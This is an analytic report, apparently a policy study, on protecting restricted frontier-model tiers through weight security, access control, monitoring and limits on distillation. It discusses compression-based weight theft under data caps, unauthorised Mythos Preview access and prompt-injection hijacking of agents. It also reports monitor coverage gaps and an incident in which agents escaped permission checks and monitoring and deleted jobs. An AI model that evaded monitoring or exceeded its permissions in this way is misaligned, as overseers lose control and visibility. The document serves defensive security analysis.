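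RAND does not present these lists as a compliance regime, and a developer could implement every measure and still have a gap. The levels are most useful for asking a company which attackers it expects to stop. The answer may change even if the defences stay the same, because AI is making attackers more capable. Anthropic (2026) reports that AI lets attackers work faster and with fewer resources, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

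### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is trying to turn the top level into something a company could build. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is its first draft, published in March 2026 with contributions from security staff at leading AI companies. The draft assumes an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. These attackers would have years to work, a budget of up to $1 billion, and access that a state has built up over decades.

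The proposed design uses a network with no outside connection. It contains "weight enclaves", smaller isolated areas that hold the most sensitive models and run only software the developer has tested and signed. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and hardware caps the rate at which data can leave it. To move more than the cap allows, such as a whole model, the developer has to carry it on encrypted physical media.

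The buildings follow much of the American specification for rooms that hold classified intelligence, including shielding against leaked radio signals and entry chambers that stop one person from following another in. Staff who enter the most sensitive areas unescorted need the highest of five grades of vetting and must work in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to guard against this kind of attacker, and leave open whether governments would have to help.

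A company cannot install all this quickly once it decides that a model is dangerous, because secure buildings take years to plan and construct, and chip makers need years to add security features. The draft notes that the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on a separate processor, and that commercial chip makers do not claim that their chips resist physical attacks. The first version of the standard therefore focuses on the measures that take longest. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

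The SL5 design is a poor fit for a privileged tier because it is meant mainly for companies whose AI systems do research internally, and it prohibits external connections. A university laboratory could not log in to an SL5 model over the internet. Its scientists would presumably have to work at a facility that met the standard, or send questions through staff there.

Some government customers already accept a milder form of this isolation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes Claude Gov, a set of models with fewer refusals for national security work. The models run on Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret data, and users need a security clearance and an accredited network. Anthropic said it did not monitor how these users used the models. Such isolation makes the weights harder for outsiders to reach, but it can also prevent the developer from seeing what vetted users are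 doing.

### Limits on outgoing data

Large models are harder to steal because their weights take up so much space. RAND cites estimates that put GPT-4's weights in the terabytes. A model's written answers are tiny by comparison, so a developer can cap the rate at which data leaves its servers without customers noticing. Even if every other defence has failed and nobody has noticed the intruder, the cap forces them to copy the weights out slowly, risking discovery the whole time.

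A thief who can send out 1 megabyte a second would need about 23 days to steal a 2-terabyte model. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, report that a thief could shrink a model's weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of performance. At 16-fold compression, the same theft would take about a day and a half, and at 100-fold, less than six hours.

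The paper relates this time to the chance of getting caught. If the developer has a fixed probability *p* of noticing the theft on any given day, a thief who needs *T* days finishes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 5%, for example, the thief who needs 23 days succeeds about 30% of the time, and the thief who needs a day and a half succeeds about 93% of the time. A real developer's chance of detection would not stay constant, but compression gives the developer much less time to notice.

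Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, usually by a factor of 2 to 4. They stop there because the compressed model has to work immediately and run quickly. A thief can compress the model further, accept more damage, and repair it later with more training. Brown and colleagues tested this by compressing a model of 1.5 billion parameters from the usual 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. After retraining on about a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the model's original training data, its accuracy on a broad exam of academic subjects was only 1.6% lower. They call this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same retraining, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed file.

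The evidence for higher compression factors is less direct. The researchers compressed Llama-3-70B and found that the reconstructed weights stayed very close to the originals even at 0.1 bits per parameter. They infer that 160-fold compression may be possible. However, close weights do not guarantee a working model, and nobody has published this test on a commercial frontier model. The exam also measured general knowledge, and severe compression might damage rare specialist knowledge, including hazardous knowledge, more than it lowers the average score. Compression also saves less if the developer already stores the weights in compressed form.

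Even at the modest figure, a developer that sets its cap by calculating how long a thief would need to send out the full file overestimates its protection by a factor of about 16. Thiergart and colleagues rely on such a cap as the last barrier around a weight enclave, and they state that it assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave. They suggest keeping outputs small, for example by removing the model's written reasoning and sending only its conclusions. If compression brings the model's size closer to that of its legitimate outputs, the developer has to lower the cap or find another control.

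Brown and colleagues also studied three defences within the model or the system that serves it. The developer can alter the weights so they compress less well. It can keep changing parts of the system to make the weights harder for an intruder to find. It can also add a forensic watermark to the weights, a hidden pattern that identifies a stolen copy as the developer's. The researchers consider all three promising and recommend the watermark most strongly because it is cheap and reasonably hard to remove.

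A watermark helps an investigator show where a model came from once a stolen copy turns up, but it does not prevent the theft. It might deter a competitor that hoped to sell the model or an employee who feared being identified. If a foreign intelligence service used its copy in private, the developer would have no copy to examine.

### What developers say about their protection

Anthropic's February report describes how it secures its model weights under ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), the stronger of two sets of protections it then applied to its models. These protections are meant to stop most attackers outside governments, such as criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Anthropic lists ten controls. It limits the rate at which data can leave sensitive systems, and a second employee has to approve any request for access to the weights. Employees' devices run only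 approved software. Staff with special cloud privileges have to log in again every hour, and a stolen password should be useless outside approved networks.

Anthropic's policy explicitly does not aim to stop state programmes that target the company, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, or sophisticated insiders. The company says that defending against them would take more investment in security than it has made so far. On RAND's scale, the stated aim is close to SL3 for outside attackers but below SL3 for insiders, and it does not reach SL4.

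The report defines a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill, as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access to them. In an online debate over whether Anthropic was meeting its own standard, one critic estimated that hundreds of people had both the opportunity and the motive to get at the weights. Some clearly worked outside Anthropic and had interests opposed to the company's, yet still seemed to count as insiders, and the critic objected that a reader of the policy would not have guessed this. The February definition makes the exclusion of such insiders plain but does not reduce the number of people with access. If the critic's estimate is even roughly right, the excluded group is a large part of the problem.

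Anthropic's next risk report, in August, kept the same boundaries. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic said that no frontier developer, including itself, can currently withstand attacks by states that have new chains of undisclosed software flaws. The risk report again lists ten controls, and the published version withholds caveats on six of them without identifying which six.

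Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder because it keeps adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies, and because it thinks AI capabilities are improving faster than defences. It also points out that better protection elsewhere makes theft more attractive. According to ai.rud.is, stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make it harder to get an unrestricted model by any means other than theft. A developer that tightens security around its privileged tier may therefore push determined attackers towards stealing the weights.

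Anthropic's judgement of the whole industry covers OpenAI and Google, but Anthropic competes with both companies and cannot inspect their systems. OpenAI's chief information security officer and a former chief information security officer of Google DeepMind both contributed to the SL5 draft. This suggests that they take the threat seriously, but it does not show how well either company guards its weights today.

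### Past leaks

In 2024 RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recalled. The first was Meta's LLaMA, in March 2023. Meta had given the weights to approved researchers, and within days someone posted them online for anyone to download. The second was a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

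Both leaks date from an earlier period and happened after the developers had given the weights to people they trusted. Neither involved a break-in at a company that kept its model on its own servers. A developer takes the same risk today if it lets a vetted laboratory run the full model on the laboratory's own machines. Today's commercial tiers mostly avoid this risk by letting customers use the model without giving them the weights. For example, contractors who misused a key to reach a restricted Claude model in April 2026 did not get its weights, according to Anthropic.

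RAND's count therefore includes no confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because the count is two years old, a state that stole weights would have strong reason to keep quiet, and the developer might not know about the theft. The two leaks also can't be used to estimate how often such thefts happen.

### Is a small privileged tier easier to guard?

A retained model that serves a few hundred laboratories needs far fewer machines than a public product with millions of users, which should make its weights easier to protect. This benefit disappears if the public machines hold the same weights, as they do for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos.

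*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains why the risk of theft depends on how many machines hold the weights. During training, a model's weights change constantly and stay within a few tightly managed clusters. Once the model goes on sale, the developer copies the finished weights to many machines, often in data centres that other companies own, and the weights sit in memory there for long periods. The developer controls its own software on those machines but not the surrounding hardware, and other customers may share the equipment. A small tier for vetted users could stay on machines that the developer owns and watches closely.

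The retained model could also run with stronger protection. Jain and colleagues say that confidential computing adds a delay of roughly 10 to 20%, which is why most models run without it. A biologist who waits hours for an analysis would probably tolerate that delay more easily than the users of a public chatbot. The researchers' own defence slows the model very little. It scrambles the weights in memory so that someone who captures the raw contents cannot easily reassemble them. They say it is meant to make theft more expensive. It does not help if the attacker controls the software that serves the model.

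The biggest advantage of a small tier may be a tighter cap on outgoing data. If the tier needs only a hundredth of the outgoing data in the earlier example, the developer can set the limit at 10 kilobytes a second. A thief would then need more than six years to send out 2 terabytes uncompressed, about 145 days at 16-fold compression and 23 days at 100-fold. The hundredfold lower cap offsets 100-fold compression, but 160-fold may be possible for a large model, which would shorten the theft to about 14 days. Brown and colleagues assume that an average text user receives about 10 pages a day, or some 30 kilobytes, so the capped connection could still serve nearly 29,000 such users if they spread their requests evenly. Security teams whose AI agents produce code all day would need much more. A removable module would need a stricter cap because it is a smaller file.

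However, if the retained model is kept separately, an attacker knows exactly where the valuable weights are. The model may run on only a few servers, but attackers can also bribe or extort people with access, and the number of those people depends on how the developer organises its staff. Some employees have to maintain the model, test it and investigate complaints from its users. Backups and the versions that researchers and testers use also create more copies. Any of these can become the less protected copy on RAND's list, and the developer has to account for all of them for as long as it keeps the model.

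Serving vetted users also limits how far the developer can isolate the model. RAND notes that models sold online must be constantly available, which rules out many forms of isolation. A developer could probably bring a small tier up to SL3, and perhaps adopt some of SL4's hardware measures, while customers still connect from their own offices. It would have to stop letting them connect that way to reach SL5 as currently drafted.

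## How do outsiders get into a restricted tier without stealing the model?

A developer can keep a retained model's weights safe and still lose control of who uses the model. Vetted users reach it over a network, so the developer must give them accounts. Their programs need API keys, strings of characters that a program sends with each request to show it has permission. Contractors who test the model and rate its answers also need access, often through platforms that other companies run. Partner organisations connect the model to their own systems and decide which of their staff may use it.

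Outsiders can exploit each of these arrangements. A criminal can trick a scientist into typing a password into a fake login page. A programmer can leave a key in a shared file, and anyone who finds it can use it, because a server that receives a valid key usually doesn't check who sent it. A contractor can lend an account to a friend. A partner can give access to someone the developer would have turned down. A cap on outgoing data doesn't help in these cases, because the intruder receives ordinary answers, as a customer would, and doesn't copy the weights.

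An outsider who gets in this way also has less work to do than one who steals the model. They need no hardware of their own, and they don't have to train away refusals if the developer has already relaxed the account's safeguards.

### Mythos Preview on launch day

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same line as Mythos 5. It withheld the model from the public because it was good at attacking software, and gave access to launch partners such as Microsoft, Apple and Google and to around 40 other organisations. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. Bloomberg based its story on documentation and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

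The group met in a Discord channel for gathering information about unreleased AI models. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group's members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

According to Bloomberg, the group got in partly through a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group then guessed the model's web address from the format Anthropic used for its other models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, traces that guess to an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, where hackers had obtained information about Anthropic's past practices. The group also used internet-sleuthing tools common among security researchers, according to IANS Research's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s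 Mythos* (2026).

A web address can be guessed, so knowing it should not have been enough to reach the model. The guess presumably worked because some system accepted the contractor's access for a model the contractor had no need to use. A developer can prevent this by checking permission separately for each model. The reported role of the Mercor data is harder to guard against, because a breach at one supplier gave outsiders the background they needed to exploit access at another, and Anthropic did not run either company's systems.

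Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond the vendor's environment. The statement did not confirm the launch-day date, the guessed address or the connection with Mercor.

The live demonstration is good evidence that the group had access when it met the reporters, but not of when that access began. Tech Brew's *Random Discord group got Anthropic Mythos before CISA* (2026) attributes the April 7 date to the group, and people who collect unreleased models might want to claim they got in on the first day. The group also said it was only curious, and Bloomberg reported that it had used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity. If that is true, the incident did little direct harm, though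 someone with worse intentions could have used the same access.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". He said thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access and that each new partner made a leak more likely. Even small individual risks add up across that many people. If 5,000 people have access and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing control of an account in a given year, the developer should expect about five such losses a year. Lindner also claimed, without offering evidence, that if a Discord group could get in, China already had.

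### Eleven months without biology classifiers

In its second risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic disclosed two failures on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the larger one. In May 2025 Anthropic first released models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic from the contractor platforms. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

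The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and the system from recording what they would have flagged. Reviewers therefore received no alerts, and nobody could find a suspicious conversation later without going back to the raw transcripts.

When Anthropic switched the classifiers off, it accidentally gave 50,000 contractors part of the access it later planned to reserve for verified biologists. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, and many could not have screened out even the least capable attackers that Anthropic plans for. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. A job in red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make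 a model misbehave, would have been enough.

To check whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to review every message people had sent during the period. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, working on the same platforms, had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use.

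Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is, the reasoning is that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated contact over weeks. thezvi (2026) doubts this in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Someone planning an attack may be stuck on only one or two problems, which a single conversation might solve. Short conversations also don't rule out repeated contact. The figures imply an average of about 2,660 exchanges per person, although these were probably spread very unevenly. The transcript review is therefore stronger evidence than the length of the conversations, but it could find only what Sonnet 5 recognised as hazardous.

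Anthropic's first risk report, in February, had rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as very low while the gap was still open. It had not considered the contractor platforms at all. Anthropic now says the risk in February was low, one step higher, and Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) gives the new rating as "low but not negligible". (A separate rating, for harm from models that act against their developers' intentions, also rose from very low to low, because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.)

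The review had found no clear misuse, so the change reflects what Anthropic learned about its own oversight. The company wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi thinks this is the right thing to worry about, and suggests that people who claim to have beaten the classifiers may only have found a route where the classifiers weren't running.

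### The contractors' key

The second failure was smaller but exposed a more restricted model. Several contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, which they used to access models outside their assigned work. They could access such models for several weeks, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

The model ran without blocking biological classifiers there, probably because of the same internal setting. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026, contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The Next Web reports that nobody took weights, reached customer data or breached Anthropic's core networks. According to ai.rud.is, the contractors' requests went through the vendor's environment, not the customer production API.

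This may well be the incident Bloomberg reported. Both incidents involve Mythos Preview, a contractor's access and a vendor's environment, and both came to light in April. The dates also fit, since a group that got in on April 7 and lost access around the time of Bloomberg's April 21 story would have had the model for two weeks. A reporter's questions could have been the outside tip.

Other details are harder to match. Bloomberg described a Discord group with one contractor among its members, who guessed an address. Anthropic described a few contractors who exploited a flaw to get a key. Both could be describing the same incident if the contractors shared the key with the group. *TechRound interviews Secure.com CEO on the future of AI security*, on a security vendor's website, says that the group used shared accounts and API keys belonging to authorised contractors. This is weak support,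 since neither Quiroz-Gutierrez nor The Next Web mentions keys when summarising Bloomberg's story.

Bloomberg also reported that the group still had access, but Anthropic already knew of the claim when it gave its statement and says it contained the key within 90 minutes of learning about it. Bloomberg may have been describing the group's access at the time of the interview. Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is says whether the two incidents are the same. They probably are, but if not, two groups reached Mythos Preview without permission within weeks of its launch.

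If there was one incident, members of the Discord channel had a model that would attack software and ran without its biology classifiers. Anthropic reviewed the logs of the key's use and considers the risk low. thezvi agrees that probably nobody used the key for weapons, and worries more that someone collected the model's answers to train another model.

### Stolen accounts and hijacked agents

Unauthorised access can come through compromised customer accounts as well as through contractors. Anthropic says it has seen attackers use a customer's compromised account or API key against that customer's own systems, data or employees. It caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. These cases show that criminals take over business accounts, but not that they have taken over accounts in a privileged tier.

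In September 2026 Anthropic described cyber operations by people who had misused its models between December 2025 and August 2026. All the cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. This is only mildly reassuring, because Anthropic could report just what its investigators had found, and it needed an outside tip to discover that contractors were using Mythos Preview. It also would not have counted use of the model out of curiosity as malicious.

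An outsider might also reach the model by hijacking a vetted user's AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. If the agent belongs to a laboratory exempt from the biology classifiers, the attacker could try to make it work on a weapon. The attacker would need no password or key, and the requests would come from a genuine account.

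Anthropic rates serious help with a biological weapon by this route as extremely unlikely, partly for economic reasons. Anyone who could reliably hijack agents could already make money by running ordinary tasks for free on other people's accounts. Ordinary agents are also easier to find than exempt ones and far more numerous. Nobody is known to have built such an operation at any scale, so the practical barriers are probably high.

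The argument applies best to large, continuous operations. Someone who wants answers to a few questions in virology does not need to hijack thousands of agents. Tricking one laboratory's agent a few times might be enough, and that attacker would go to more trouble than free computing is worth. The attacker would still have to get the answers out without the laboratory noticing. Vetted users can make this harder by keeping exempt agents off the open internet, though an agent that cannot search for papers is less useful to a scientist.

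### Checking who is using an account

Phishing-resistant login protects against fake login pages. It replaces the password with a cryptographic key stored on the user's phone, computer or a small separate device. The key works only on the genuine website, so a fake page receives nothing the attacker can reuse. OpenAI has required this kind of login for its most permissive cyber models since June 2026.

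Stronger login checks would probably not have prevented either incident at Anthropic. A contractor who already has access can log in properly and then pass the access on. API keys work without a login, since programs use them when nobody is at the keyboard. Malware on a vetted user's computer can take over a session after the user has logged in. A developer can limit the damage by making keys expire quickly, restricting each one to particular models and accepting it only from the partner's network, much as Anthropic does for its staff's privileged access.

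Identity checks are meant to stop people from getting an account under false pretences. Anthropic has said that it manually vets users whom it exempts from its classifiers, examining whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with Anthropic's policies and how well it protects information. Information security matters because someone who would never have passed the vetting can gain access through a partner with poor security.

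Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy page (Anthropic, 2026) reproduces an October 2024 plan that calls this vetting a "compensating control", meaning that the company can relax safeguards on the model because it has checked the partner's trustworthiness and purpose. On the contractor platforms, Anthropic relaxed the safeguards by accident and left the checks to vendors, so neither control was working properly.

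Even careful vetting can miss risky individuals when the developer approves whole organisations. A legitimate university may have a student who shares a login, or a researcher who becomes dangerous years after joining. The developer can check each named user, but this costs more and makes the programme slower to join. Identity checks also can't show whether someone else is using an approved person's account today.

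### Watching what the account does

Monitoring can catch an intruder who gets past the login. A vetted laboratory that studies plant diseases has no obvious reason to ask for software exploits, and a burst of requests at night from a new country is reason to phone the laboratory. But many intruders are hard to distinguish from real users because the work is dual-use. For example, an attacker who takes over a virologist's account may ask much the same questions as the virologist.

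Developers also do not examine everything they could. ai.rud.is gives figures for the monitors that check Anthropic's internal traffic for misbehaving models. One monitor covers 25% of the consequential actions that common coding agents take, but only 0.2% of other internal API traffic that involves tools and about 0.02% of the rest. Staff review about 50 cases a week by hand. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

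Sampling can still reveal an intruder who uses a model heavily. If a developer examines a random 0.2% of requests, the chance that at least one of an intruder's requests gets examined is 2% for ten requests, about 63% for 500 and about 95% for 1,500. The monitor then has to recognise the request as suspicious. If the privileged tier is small, the developer could examine all of its traffic.

Monitoring also works only on traffic that passes through it. An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company was not logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which ran without the usual permission checks and also escaped monitoring. Anthropic learned about them because one deleted a large number of jobs. The company believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. An intruder who only read the model's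 answers would leave no such damage to notice.

Monitoring over time depends on keeping the data. Anthropic's 30-day retention gives investigators a month to connect related requests or discover that an account has changed hands. The failure on the contractor platforms lasted eleven months, and Anthropic could check the whole period because it still had the transcripts. If the same fault had affected customers whose data the company deleted after 30 days, it could have reviewed less than a tenth of that period.

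Keeping a privileged tier's logs for longer gives thieves more to steal. The logs would contain hazardous answers, unpublished research and details of unpatched software flaws. A thief who copied them would get some of the unredacted model's most dangerous output without access to the model. But a developer that exempts some customers from retention, as Anthropic does for part of its cyber programme, is less likely to discover that someone else is using those customers' accounts.

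### After the developer cuts off access

Revocation, which means cancelling an account or key, is quick once the developer knows what to cancel. Anthropic took 90 minutes to contain the contractors' key, but Mythos Preview had been within reach for about two weeks. The response took less than half a percent of that time, so earlier detection would have shortened the exposure far more than a faster response.

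Someone who misuses an account loses the model when the developer cuts off access and keeps only the answers, whereas a thief with the weights keeps the model itself. Until then, the developer can limit how much the account uses, update the remaining classifiers and record the questions. The intruder can train the model further only if the developer offers that as a service.

Even brief access can be enough to do harm. The Next Web reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious vulnerabilities overnight and had working exploits by morning. Mozilla used a preview of the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. An intruder with two weeks of access could have collected such exploits and used them long after losing access.

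If the developer has logs, it can see which flaws the intruder found and warn the companies whose software contains them. The exploits stop working once those companies release a fix and their customers install it. A thief who runs stolen weights in private leaves no such record and can keep looking for new flaws. Logs help less when the answers concern biology, because the developer may learn what the intruder asked and alert the authorities, but it can't disable a laboratory method with a software update.

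## Can the retained model's knowledge leak through its answers?

Someone who loses access to a retained model keeps the answers it has already given. A single answer, such as a working exploit or a laboratory protocol, may be dangerous by itself. A large collection of answers also makes distillation possible, which means training another model (the "student") on the answers of the strong model (the "teacher").

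A distiller writes anywhere from a few thousand to many millions of questions about the skills it wants. It sends them to the teacher model, saves the answers and often discards the poor ones. It then fine-tunes the student model until it gives similar answers to the same questions. If the questions are varied enough, the student also improves on related questions the teacher never received.

AI companies routinely distil their own models. Google distilled its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as Toner explained in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Academics also distil commercial models for research, which the field mostly regards as legitimate if the result doesn't compete with the company's products.

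### What a student learns

Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, testified that distillation cannot steal an entire model and works only as part of a larger training process. Distillers see only the teacher model's answers to their own queries, not its weights, so they need a student model that already handles language well.

The student model may still learn more than the questions covered. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes company research in which distilling a frontier model helped a student model gain dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity, even when the collected requests and replies contained little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to the student picking up general reasoning, which helps with nearly every task. It gave no figures for the effect.

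The teacher model's safeguards mostly do not transfer to the student, just as someone who steals a model does not get its classifiers. The student learns to refuse only if the distiller leaves refusals in the training data.

### Campaigns that companies have reported

Most of the public figures come from Anthropic. In February 2026, it said that three Chinese developers had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Anthropic, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). By September, Anthropic's counts were much higher.

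| Developer | Exchanges claimed in February 2026 | Exchanges claimed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | none | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

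Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so these developers went through proxy services that open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers. Bans had limited effect. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba's traffic moved to another. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

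OpenAI made similar accusations in a February memo to a House committee, saying that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around its defences, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2026).

These are the companies' own claims. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns with high confidence through internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. But it competes with the developers it accuses, and it argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for export controls on chips. In September, three US agencies, including the FBI, named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The advisory supports the claims, although the agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' records. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the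 allegations and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

The sources also disagree about how much the students gained. The agencies call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. Toner, testifying five months earlier, thought it was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and said public information was not enough to settle the question.

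None of this shows that anyone has distilled a retained model. Anthropic says that all the campaigns it found after February targeted generally available models, and that it has seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. Most of the distillers wanted commercially useful skills such as coding and using software tools. Zhipu also wanted cyber skills and tried to get them from Fable, but gave up after Fable's safeguards degraded the results. It switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because its staff judged that those models had weaker safeguards. Fable's safeguards seem to have worked, but partly because Zhipu had easier targets.

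### Harmless answers and harmful skills

A student model may become more hazardous by training on a teacher model's answers, even if none of those answers is hazardous. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, tested this with four open-weight student models of 8 to 72 billion parameters, altered so that they never refuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the main teacher, wrote instructions for making 5,000 ordinary organic molecules, after the researchers had removed any that looked useful for weapons. They fine-tuned each student on these answers and then gave it eight tasks about producing and handling chemical weapons.

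They reported the result as the share of the gap between student and teacher that the training closed:

share recovered = (*F* − *W*) / (*S* − *W*)

*W* is the student's score before training, *F* is its score after training, and *S* is the teacher's score with its safeguards bypassed. A student that learned nothing would recover 0%, and one that matched the teacher would recover 100%.

Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the smallest student, Llama 3.1 8B, recovered 24.7%. Training on chemistry textbooks, or on answers the student had written itself, helped little or made the student worse. Training on the teacher's answers about inorganic chemistry recovered only 11.2%, although these answers were similar in length and format, so the student was not just copying the teacher's style. With a newer teacher, Claude 4 Opus, the same Llama model recovered 71.1%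 of the original gap.

The researchers repeated the experiment on a demonstration system guarded by strict classifiers. The system refused 99.92% of their questions about making harmless molecules, so they found other harmless questions that it would answer and collected 4,035 replies. The classifiers made answers harder to collect but did not reduce their value for training, since a student trained on these replies recovered 49.0%, compared with 47.2% for one trained on answers from a similar model without the classifiers.

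These percentages sound more alarming than the students' abilities justify. On harmless chemistry, published procedures scored 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 8, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.6 and Llama scored 0.8. A student that closed the whole gap between Llama and Claude would probably still write worse instructions than a chemistry journal. The scores came from another AI model, which agreed with human experts on 88% of the pairs they compared but missed about half the mistakes the researchers had planted. Nobody tried the instructions in a laboratory.

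### A teacher with its safeguards lifted

A vetted user can put hazardous questions to a retained model directly. Kaunismaa and colleagues compared training on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers about chemical weapons with training on its harmless answers. The chemical weapons answers recovered 50.9% of the gap, compared with 33.7% for the harmless ones. The researchers had removed every answer that mentioned a chemical used in the test tasks. Someone distilling a model in practice would have no reason to do that and could ask about the exact chemical they wanted, so the advantage of an unguarded teacher may be larger than this comparison suggests.

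The teacher's ability mattered more than its safeguards. Harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus taught the student more than hazardous answers from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because Fable and Mythos share weights, the public can already collect harmless answers from a very capable teacher, and the privileged tier adds the hazardous ones.

Redacting the public model might not prevent this kind of distillation either. A redacted model that can still answer questions about ordinary organic chemistry could probably be used to train a student model in it. Kaunismaa and colleagues did not test a redacted teacher model, and results from chemistry may not apply to virology or hacking.

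Once the student model works, the distiller no longer needs the teacher and can use or share the student as freely as a thief can use stolen weights.

### When one answer is enough

Someone who wants to carry out one attack may need only one of the model's answers, whereas distillation takes thousands because it aims to reproduce an ability. A vetted user can leak that answer by forwarding an email, losing a laptop or publishing too much detail in a paper. The developer would see nothing unusual, because the account made a normal request and received a normal answer.

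The document is more dangerous if it is correct. A recipient can easily check an exploit by running it against their own copy of the software. A biological or chemical protocol is harder to check, and Kaunismaa and colleagues note that one small mistake can ruin a whole procedure. A recipient without expertise may not notice the mistake. The most dangerous version is therefore probably the copy that a vetted laboratory has tested and corrected, rather than the model's first answer. The laboratory keeps that copy in its own files, where the developer's safeguards have no effect.

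Answers can also leak through other AI services. Anthropic claims that Moonshot secretly sent Claude almost 300,000 requests from its own customers over ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The requests included one engineer's internal code and working login details from several large Chinese companies. Anthropic also says that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts from data vendors, which had got them from apps that people used to reach Claude. A scientist who pastes a protocol from the retained model into a cheaper chatbot to tidy the wording could expose it the same way. Vetted users can reduce this risk by connecting to the retained model directly and keeping its hazardous answers out of other services.

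### Limiting and detecting collection

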